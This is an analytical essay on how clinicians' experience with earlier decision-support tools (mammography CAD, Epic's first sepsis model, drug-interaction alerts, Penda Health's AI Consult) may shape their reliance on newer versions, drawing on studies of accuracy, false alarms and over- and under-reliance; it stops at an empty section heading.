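Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analysed a digitized mammogram and marked areas that might be cancer, mainly masses and calcifications (tiny deposits of calcium). Manufacturers intended it to catch what radiologists overlooked. The radiologist first read the images without the marks, then looked at the marks and decided whether any needed follow-up.

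US regulators approved CAD in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. By 2015 the software cost Americans more than $400 million a year. The spread of CAD is weak evidence that radiologists trusted it, because a clinic could charge for CAD whether or not its radiologists paid attention to the marks.

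Radiologists had good reason to doubt the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD). *In CAD We Trust?* (Yeager, 2012) reports an estimate by the imaging researcher Robert Nishikawa. Of 1,000 women who attend screening, about four have cancer, and a radiologist may miss one of the four. CAD put an average of two false marks on each four-image mammogram, so a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would have to dismiss about 4,000 false marks to find two cancers she would have missed. Even if CAD marked every cancer, including those she had already seen, only about one mark in 500 would be correct.

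Radiologists also lost confidence when CAD left an odd-looking area unmarked. Developers had designed it to find cancer, not every unusual area, so some radiologists thought it had missed something when it was right not to mark the area. Nishikawa was almost certain that clinics reviewing their missed cancers would find some that CAD had marked and a radiologist had dismissed. Without such reviews, radiologists were in the same learning trap as before, because they routinely saw false marks but seldom learned which of the marks they dismissed were right.

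### What the population studies found

Early tests on selected mammograms had been promising, but results from ordinary clinics were mixed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* contrasts two studies. In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton found that CAD did not make readings more accurate at the clinics that used it. A year later, a team led by Gromet found that it helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small increase in recalls (requests to return for more tests).

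Fenton's team studied 43 clinics in three states, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

| | Seven early clinics, before CAD | Seven early clinics, with CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
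| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the seven early clinics, biopsies rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity rose, possibly by chance, since only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that clinics recalled about 157 more women for each additional cancer found. In the later data, CAD improved neither sensitivity nor specificity, though radiologists who used it found slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue.

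### Dismissing marks but trusting silence

Even in the early clinics, radiologists dismissed nearly all of CAD's marks. At two false marks per mammogram, they saw about 2,000 for every 1,000 women. They recalled 31 more women per 1,000 than before, or about one extra recall for every 65 marks. In the later data, they recalled no more women with CAD than without it.

Experiments have also produced contrasting results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), all 19 radiologists recalled more women when they used CAD, and 17 also caught more cancers. Lehman and colleagues cite a large 2014 experiment in which CAD marks had no overall influence on readers.

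Radiologists may have learned over the years to ignore the marks, but the evidence is indirect. The later studies involved different readers, digital images instead of film, and probably newer software. Fenton's team found no sign that the effect of CAD changed over time, although the clinics had used it for only 18 months on average. Lehman and colleagues got the same results when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD.

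Radiologists who dismiss CAD's marks can still show automation bias. Lehman and colleagues separately analysed 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their specificity was similar, but they caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without. They may have searched unmarked areas less carefully when using CAD. In an earlier experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues, if CAD had not marked a visible tumour without calcifications, radiologists were less likely to call it abnormal. Taib's readers made the same kind of error with current AI.

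This doesn't fit the finding by Dixon and colleagues that false alarms also make people rely less on the absence of an alarm. But the 107 radiologists may have seen different patients at the clinics where they used CAD, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. If the pattern is real, a radiologist could complain about CAD's false marks and still miss cancers because of CAD.

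### Attitudes to current AI

Many researchers call the new products "AI-CAD", which encourages comparison with the older CAD products. According to Allegretto's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*, Nathaniel Hendrix and colleagues suggested that experience with CAD might affect radiologists' attitudes to AI. They invited 150 US breast radiologists to choose between hypothetical AI products with different features, and 66 responded. Between 46% and 60% intended to adopt any of the tools. Another 26% to 33% were enthusiastic about AI but lost interest if a tool lacked the features they wanted.

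The radiologists preferred a tool that would catch 94% of cancers, mark fewer than a quarter of mammograms and show its marks only after they had finished their own reading. Frustration with false marks could explain this preference, but so could simply wanting an accurate tool. Hendrix and colleagues varied the products' features but did not compare radiologists with different histories of using CAD, so their suggestion about past experience remains untested.

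A 2026 survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging compared AI users with non-users. According to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, about 47% of respondents had AI for detecting breast cancer.

| Effect of AI | Non-users who expected it | Users who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer recalls | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Fewer biopsies | 36.4% | 9.1% |
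| Less burnout | 56.0% | 29.4% |

The users and non-users are different people, so the figures don't show that anyone's expectations were disappointed. The users may have expected little from the start. The comparison also leaves out whether respondents had worked with CAD, so neither survey links a person's past use to her present attitude. Still, most non-users expected AI to reduce recalls, although CAD had increased them in the early clinics, so their expectations evidently did not come from CAD alone.

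A third survey, Dawar's *Radiologist Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, asked 118 breast radiologists at six US academic centres about both generations of software. They answered in late 2025, before they began using an AI product called Transpara in a trial. Of these radiologists, 111 considered newer AI tools helpful, but only 71 said the same of traditional CAD. So at least 40 radiologists called AI helpful but did not call CAD helpful.

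This is the best evidence against the idea that distrust of CAD simply carries over to AI, but it has limits. The radiologists had agreed to take part in an AI trial, which sceptics might have declined. The results do not show how much each radiologist had used CAD, and someone with a favourable opinion of the software won't necessarily follow its advice.

Experience with CAD could also have left radiologists with a more specific worry. Among the same radiologists, 65% were concerned that AI would lead them to recall too many women, and only 8% that it would make them miss cancers. CAD was known for excess recalls. If radiologists watch mainly for false marks, they may be less prepared for tumours the software fails to mark.

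Experience with the new products can also lead radiologists to distrust AI. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 162 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, over half of whom used AI-based detection. Lack of trust was a barrier to adoption for 63.3%, and about three quarters named surgical scars as a common source of false marks. The response rate was only 7.2%, so these views may not be typical.

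### Recalls in the ScreenTrustCAD study

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, recorded how radiologists responded to an AI's advice. Two radiologists and an AI product from Lunit each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. The radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a panel of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

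*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the panel's decisions according to who had flagged the mammogram. The first four columns below use the counts and percentages in Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The last column is the number of cancers found divided by the number of flagged mammograms, including those of women whom the panel did not recall.

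| Flagged by | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 97 |

The panel recalled women about a third as often when only the AI had flagged them as when only one radiologist had. Yet among the women recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI as in those flagged only by one radiologist. In *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, Murphy took this as a sign that radiologists trust people more than AI, even when the AI is more accurate.

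However, comparing 22% with 3.4% exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in a larger share of them. Counting all the flagged mammograms, the AI's flags led to about twice as many cancers as a single radiologist's, not six times as many. The figures also don't show whether the panel relied too little on the AI. If none of the other 1,800 women had cancer, the panel was right every time it overruled the AI, but if 19 of them did, it rejected half of the correct flags. When Dembrower and colleagues published their results, they had not yet analysed the cancers found after screening.

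The lower two rows are harder to explain away. The panel recalled fewer women flagged by the AI and one radiologist than women flagged by two radiologists, although the first group yielded about seven times as many cancers. The two groups could have had equally many cancers only if about 52 of the 269 women whom two radiologists flagged but the panel did not recall had cancer, and a rate of about one in five is implausible. The panel apparently gave the AI's opinion too little weight compared with a second radiologist's.

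Distrust is one possible reason. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues suggest another, that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had already seen nothing suspicious in it. The panel may have found nothing either, and hesitated to send a woman who looked healthy for tests. The software also could not explain a flag the way a colleague could. Panel members may not have known how often the AI's flags were right.

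General hostility to AI seems an unlikely explanation. In *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 38 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists were positive or somewhat positive about AI in screening. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported that the ScreenTrustCAD hospital later replaced one of its two readers with the software. Experience with older CAD is an even weaker explanation, because Swedish screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, so the panel members may never have worked with CAD. The study did not examine whether they had.

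German radiologists accepted AI warnings more often. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software prompted radiologists to look again at mammograms it rated highly suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 91 diagnoses per 1,000 warnings. The German software showed warnings for 0.9% of mammograms, whereas in Sweden the AI alone flagged 3.4%. Radiologists may therefore accept warnings more often when the software is more selective, though the products and procedures also differed.

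A British experiment included some of the follow-up that the Swedish results lacked. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers settled 8,732 cases from a set of 50,000 women whose later health the researchers knew. The readers rejected many of the AI's unnecessary recalls, but they also rejected its recalls of some women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds. Strictly speaking, those later cancers made the rejections under-reliance, even if the early signs were too faint to justify a recall.

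### How far current tools differ from CAD

The strongest evidence on current tools comes from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026). The trial compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which the AI software Transpara marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists.

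Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 cancers diagnosed between screenings per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The sensitivity figures are not directly comparable with the American ones, because US clinics screen women more often and the US researchers counted missed cancers over a shorter period. Still, AI improved on two readers, a harder standard to beat than the single reader CAD failed to improve on in Lehman's data.

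False marks have become less common too. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* compared an older CAD product with an AI product on the same images. Among 242 women without cancer, CAD put false marks on 83% of mammograms and the AI on 52%. The AI made 69% fewer false marks per image. Both products marked all three cancers in the set, but three cases are too few to compare their sensitivity.

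When an AI product flags only mammograms that score above a threshold, a flag is far more likely to indicate cancer than a CAD mark was. AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* reports that, in a study of 24,543 women, the software flagged 6.2% of mammograms and 8.7% of those flags were correct. If CAD had marked every cancer and 83% of the healthy women in that group, less than 1% of the mammograms it marked would have shown cancer.

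A radiologist who gave her experience with CAD its full weight could hardly ever learn to trust such a tool. Suppose she saw 40 correct marks and 20,000 false ones over five years. Suppose also that she takes flags seriously once she believes at least 5% of them are correct, which is roughly the share of US recalls that turn out to be cancer. In the simple Bayesian model, she would need about 26,000 flags from the new software to reach that threshold, which would take about 200 years at 2,000 mammograms a year. If she gave her old counts only 1% of their weight, she would need about 240 flags, or two years. The radiologists in Dawar's survey who thought poorly of CAD but well of AI must therefore have treated the two as almost separate products, or based their opinion on published results instead of their own experience.

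Some of what radiologists learned from CAD still applies. In one study, AI produced nearly three times as many individual false findings as radiologists did, often because of harmless calcifications (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Good results with one type of image also may not carry over to another. A version of Transpara, tested on its own, would have recalled significantly more women than radiologists did on tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, according to a separate report (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

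### Clinics that switched from CAD to AI

*Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, from the company DeepHealth, comes closest to observing the change from one generation of software to the next. The 95 radiologists, at 109 US facilities, used only older CAD tools until May 2022. From August to December 2022 they had AI that outlined and rated suspicious areas, and a second AI check sent possible missed cancers to a breast specialist.

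Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve the PPV of Mammography Recalls for General Radiologists?* (2026) gives figures that appear to come from this comparison. With AI, radiologists without specialist training in breast imaging recalled 10.4% of women, up from 9.06%. Of the women recalled, 3.89% had cancer, up from 3.38%. Multiplying the rates gives about 4.0 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 3.1. That is one additional cancer for every 14 extra recalls, compared with one for every 157 when clinics first adopted CAD.

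These clinics evidently benefited from better software despite years of false marks. But much of the gain may have come from the specialist's second look, and a radiologist who still ignored most of the AI's marks would not show up in the averages. DeepHealth could check for this in its own records by counting how often each radiologist dismissed a correct mark in the first months after the switch, and comparing long-time CAD users with recent graduates.

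## Alert systems replaced by newer versions: sepsis in US hospitals and primary care in Kenya

Mammography clinics replaced CAD with a different kind of product, but two other tools had something closer to an ordinary update, with the new version keeping the old name. Epic Systems, whose electronic health record many US hospitals use, released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and Penda Health launched a second version of AI Consult in January 2025. Clinicians had different reasons to ignore the first versions. Epic's model was often wrong, whereas AI Consult usually gave good advice, but clinicians had to ask for it.

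### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model, a logistic regression, adds up weighted facts from the patient's record to produce a new risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes.

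In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of this version. They found an AUC of 0.63, not much better than the 0.5 that guessing would give. The model triggered alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. If 7 in every 100 hospitalizations involved sepsis, roughly one in eight flagged patients would have had it.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7.6% of alerts in two county emergency departments were correct. When patients had sepsis, about half of the alerts came after it had begun.

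Clinicians learn to ignore a tool when its alerts come late, even if the diagnosis is right, because they learn nothing new from the warning. The first version may have been more prone to late alerts because it used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A nurse could therefore have had a poor opinion of the alerts because of both false alarms and lateness, and a higher positive predictive value would address only the false alarms.

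### Michigan's pause in April 2020

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked this complaint against records from Michigan and three other health systems. They applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

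Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% of patients triggered an alert on an average day, compared with 21% three weeks after. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, partly because they had cancelled elective surgery, but daily alerts still rose from 953 to 1,363.

The nurses were therefore right that alerts had increased. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, which may not have fallen, since the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even correct alerts can burden staff who are already stretched.

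The model's behaviour changed because the patients changed, even though Epic had not updated it. Two nurses who remember "the old version" may therefore remember it behaving quite differently, depending on when they worked with it. If a system's worst behaviour shapes trust most, as Lee and See report, those weeks in 2020 could have affected nurses' trust more than the quieter years around them.

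### What version 2 changed

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Health systems can also train it on their own past patients before they start using it. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

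Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version at four health systems, including the University of Michigan. The data cover 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits between August 2023 and March 2025. After each health system switched, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 kept scoring the same patients in the background, hidden from staff, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
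|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, and it gave useful warning more often. In the sepsis cases it detected, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis).

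Yet a nurse could easily have missed the improvement. At Michigan, version 2 had a positive predictive value of 13% and a specificity of 83% at the 60% threshold. By those figures, it would flag about 19% of patients, and about one in eight of those patients would have sepsis. Version 1's alerts looked almost the same in the 2021 test, occurring in 18% of hospitalizations. The share of sepsis cases missed would fall from 67% to 40%, but missed cases are the errors a nurse is least likely to notice.

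The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different patients, and 60% was the researchers' benchmark, which may differ from Michigan's own setting. The 2026 study also left out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because version 2 gives no reliable score that early. If those cases were counted as missed, the model would have caught 42% of the total.

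A hospital could instead raise the threshold and use the better model to cut false alarms, but the change might still be hard to notice. Suppose the share of correct alerts doubles from 10% to 20%. In 20 alerts, a nurse would expect four to be correct instead of two. But there is about a one-in-five chance that two or fewer will be correct, which would make the new version look no better than the old one.

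How accurate the alerts seem to a clinician also depends on how long she follows the patient. Over a whole hospital stay, one in every four to eight scores above the threshold belonged to a patient who later developed sepsis. Only one in every 21 to 35 belonged to a patient who developed it within the next 12 hours. A nurse who follows a patient only until her shift ends would therefore think version 2 much less accurate than a doctor who reads the discharge summary would.

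### Did clinicians respond differently?

These four health systems had all used version 1 for live alerts, and when they switched versions they changed only the model in the alert workflow. Their records therefore allowed an unusually clear comparison of whether nurses started following more of the correct alerts or kept dismissing them at the old rate. But Wong, Currey and colleagues were measuring the models' accuracy and did not count how clinicians responded to the alerts.

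The study contains one indirect clue about whether treatment increased after the switch. The number of patients who met the sepsis criteria stayed in line with earlier years. Those criteria depend partly on whether clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, so a large increase in treatment would probably have raised the number. The number would not change if a nurse called a doctor two hours earlier for a patient who would have received antibiotics anyway.

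Michigan would be the most interesting place to check whether nurses treated the new alerts like the old ones. Some nurses there had reason to, since they had complained about version 1 in 2020, and version 2 was less accurate there than at the other three systems when it arrived in late 2024. But four and a half years had passed, and many of those nurses may have left.

Interviews with users of Epic's sepsis alerts suggest that inaccuracy is only one reason clinicians dismiss them. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, and a better model should produce fewer of these. But they also dismissed alerts when they were busy with an urgent task, when they were not on the team looking after the patient, or when colleagues were already investigating sepsis. They also disliked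 having to leave the alert window to review the patient's record. Replacing the model but keeping the same alert window would not address most of these complaints.

Version 1 may also influence clinicians who never used it. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. A doctor who uses version 2 and reads that average could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that her alerts are hardly better than guessing.

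### Drug alerts and alert fatigue

Prescribing software has a much longer record of ignored warnings. Researchers often blame alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quoting earlier work, defines this as "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" after repeated exposure. According to the review, fatigue with one kind of alert may also make doctors less responsive to others. If so, alert fatigue would resemble the system-wide loss of trust that Keller and Rice found with the aids in a simulated drone.

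Doctors override most drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. High override rates can therefore occur when sensible doctors reject poor alerts or when tired doctors dismiss good ones.

The same ambiguity affects one of the few long time series. At two large academic medical centres, the share of allergy alerts that doctors overrode rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Growing fatigue would explain the rise, but so would a growing number of irrelevant alerts, which doctors would dismiss even without fatigue.

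If doctors override alerts because the alerts are poor, they should override fewer once the alerts become more precise. Two studies offer weak evidence of this, although neither followed the same doctors before and after a change in alerts.

| | Primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, 2009–2011 | A large teaching hospital, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about interactions between drugs | 24,849, screened to remove unimportant ones | 38,409, all classed as very severe |
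| Overridden | 60% | 88.2% |

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports the Harvard figures, and *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports those from the teaching hospital. Doctors overrode fewer of the screened alerts, as one would expect if precision matters. But the teaching hospital's doctors treated different patients, used different software and worked about a decade later, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

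The hospital's alerts also show that a warning can be classed as severe without being precise. Pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. The software checked for interacting drugs over too long a period and did not account for patient data such as heart-rhythm measurements. One combination of blood thinners caused 49.8% of all the alerts. Fixing that rule would immediately cut the number of alerts by almost half, but the hospital's doctors would still be in the habit of dismissing alerts, which they had formed largely in response to faulty ones.

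Clinicians can also respond wrongly to precise alerts. In the Harvard-linked practices, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode 60 of every 100 alerts, so if that share held for every override, about 19 of the 60 were mistakes. Assuming that the 40 accepted alerts were all correct, clinicians rejected 19 of 59 correct alerts, an under-reliance of 32%. Some of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage.

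Clinicians may override fewer alerts after an update without having regained their trust in the system. Suppose a nurse acts on 70% of correct sepsis alerts and 5% of false ones. If 10% of alerts are correct, she overrides 88.5% of all alerts. If a new version raises the share of correct alerts to 20%, she overrides 82%, although she responds to correct and false alerts at the same rates as before. To find out whether the new version had changed her behaviour, a hospital would have to track the share of correct alerts she acts on instead of her overall override rate.

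### AI Consult before 2025

Penda's clinicians had a better first experience with decision support. Most of them are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees into its record system to remind them of national guidelines for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from about 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%, though other efforts to improve quality began at the same time. The decision trees covered too few conditions to help with most of the problems patients bring to a clinic.

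With the first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, clinicians could ask for feedback on any visit, either as a whole or in one area, such as documentation or patient management. Penda's quality team scored the feedback in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The remaining case had too little documentation to assess.

Even so, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the reviewers noted many cases where clinicians did not act on correct and practical advice. This is under-reliance, but judging by the audit, past bad advice is unlikely to be the cause. Asking for feedback took effort, and clinicians who did not ask could not learn that the advice was good. The learning trap can therefore arise even when the tool is accurate.

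### The background version and the first month

The background version showed green, yellow or red signals without clinicians having to ask. Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics, giving 57 access to it and 49 no access from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The software also ran for the second group but hid its output, so Penda could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

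The first month was an induction period, with training at the start but no organized effort to increase uptake. Penda fixed several problems that month. Clinicians had complained about requests for tests that the clinics did not offer, so developers adjusted the model's instructions. Responses had slowed as more people used the system at once, and engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. Earlier testing had uncovered a worse fault, in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing.

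Penda tracked the "left in red" rate to see whether clinicians acted on the alerts. The rate is the share of visits in which the software's last rating of at least one part of the visit, such as the diagnosis or treatment, was still red. Clinicians could acknowledge a red pop-up and continue without changing anything. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those who did not. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that most were of high quality, so its clinicians were dismissing good advice from the new version as they had from the old one.

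Korom and colleagues describe ordinary obstacles behind this, though it could look like a habit carried over from the first version. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the warning came too late. Others had already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

### Coaching and fewer red alerts

In March, Penda began actively managing how clinicians used AI Consult. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how they used it and gave weekly feedback. Managers told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they compared with everyone else's, which surprised many clinicians. Penda also publicly recognized clinicians who used the tool well and coached others to write their notes during the visit. The left-in-red rate then fell substantially among clinicians who could see the alerts.

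The fall shows that the same clinicians can change how they respond to a tool within weeks, without a new release, but not that they became better at telling good advice from bad. A clinician could lower her rate, and so improve her ranking, by following every red alert, including the wrong ones. She might also have turned some alerts green by completing her notes without changing the patient's treatment. Because most alerts were sound, the risk of over-reliance was small, but it would grow if a later version made more errors, since Penda had trained its clinicians to clear the warnings.

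Among clinicians with access to the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues conclude that these clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that trigger a warning. If so, experience with the tool improved their work even before it gave any advice on a given visit. Vicente and Matute's participants, by contrast, absorbed the errors of a biased AI.

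Part of the decline might have come from the adjustments Penda made during induction, since a more lenient tool raises fewer red alerts. The clinicians whose alerts were hidden provide a check, because lenient settings would have lowered their rate too, whereas learning from the alerts could have lowered the rate only among clinicians who saw them.

Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and the difference was larger after the induction period. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model GPT-4o powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

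### The randomized trial

A larger trial measuring patients' health followed almost immediately at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care elsewhere or a harmful error.

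Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 8.6% of the others. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%.

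An expert panel examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert, and assessed both the advice and the clinician's response.

| The panel's rating of the advice | Cases | The clinician's response | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Neutral | 40 | Did not follow it | 232 |
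| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | | |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | | |

The advice was sound in 918 cases. Clinicians completely ignored 232 outputs, which could have included anywhere from none to all of the 82 that were not sound. They therefore ignored between 150 and 232 sound outputs, or 16% to 25% of the sound advice.

Partial compliance seems to have been the bigger problem. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 289 of these must have been among the 573 partial responses, because clinicians ignored the advice or followed it fully in only 427 cases. A study that treated any change after an alert as acceptance would have counted these partial responses as successes. The reported totals do not show how many clinicians followed the 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice, so the rate of over-reliance cannot be calculated from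 them.

Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may be one reason clinicians followed so little of it in full. But the two studies measured different things. The left-in-red rate counts visits and depends on the model's own ratings, while the panel read individual alerts and made its own judgment of how clinicians responded.

Agweyu and colleagues also describe the trial's model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The rollout had ended in April, so clinicians who took part in both apparently received advice from a newer model in the trial, with the same coloured symbols as before.

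### Why these histories do not isolate memory

Researchers cannot show from either the US or the Kenyan history that memory of an old version affects reliance on a new one, because they cannot hold everything else constant or even measure it all.

| | Epic's sepsis model at four health systems | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher with version 2 | Good in both versions, but no direct comparison |
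| Interface | Same alert workflow | A button became automatic signals and pop-ups |
| Training and management | No workflow change, but several years and a pandemic since the early complaints | Training, coaching, rankings and public recognition |
| Responses to the old version | No count | Use in about 60% of visits, with notes on ignored advice |
| Responses to the new version | No count | Left-in-red rate, and 1,000 reviewed cases |

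The change to the sepsis model was simple, but data on how clinicians responded are missing. Penda collected plenty of data on responses to AI Consult but changed almost everything at once. Clinicians might have acted on more of the advice because they trusted it, because they could no longer overlook it, or because a manager was watching their score. Even the size of the change is unclear, because "use in 60% of visits" has no equivalent for software that runs in every visit.

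Neither history shows whether distrust persists after a tool improves. Clinicians had little reason to distrust the first AI Consult. Many clinicians had reason to distrust version 1 of the sepsis model, but it is unknown how they treated its successor.

Penda may nevertheless hold the data for a good test of past experience. The trial began four days after the rollout ended, and many of the same clinical officers presumably took part in both. During the rollout, they had been randomly assigned to 11 weeks with either visible or hidden alerts. Among those the trial then assigned to AI Consult, researchers could compare how often each group followed sound and unsound advice. The trial report compares clinicians with and without the tool, but not these two groups. Such a comparison would show the effect of having used and been coached on the same version. It would not test how clinicians respond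 to a new release, but it would come closer than most experiments have.

### Workload as a rival explanation

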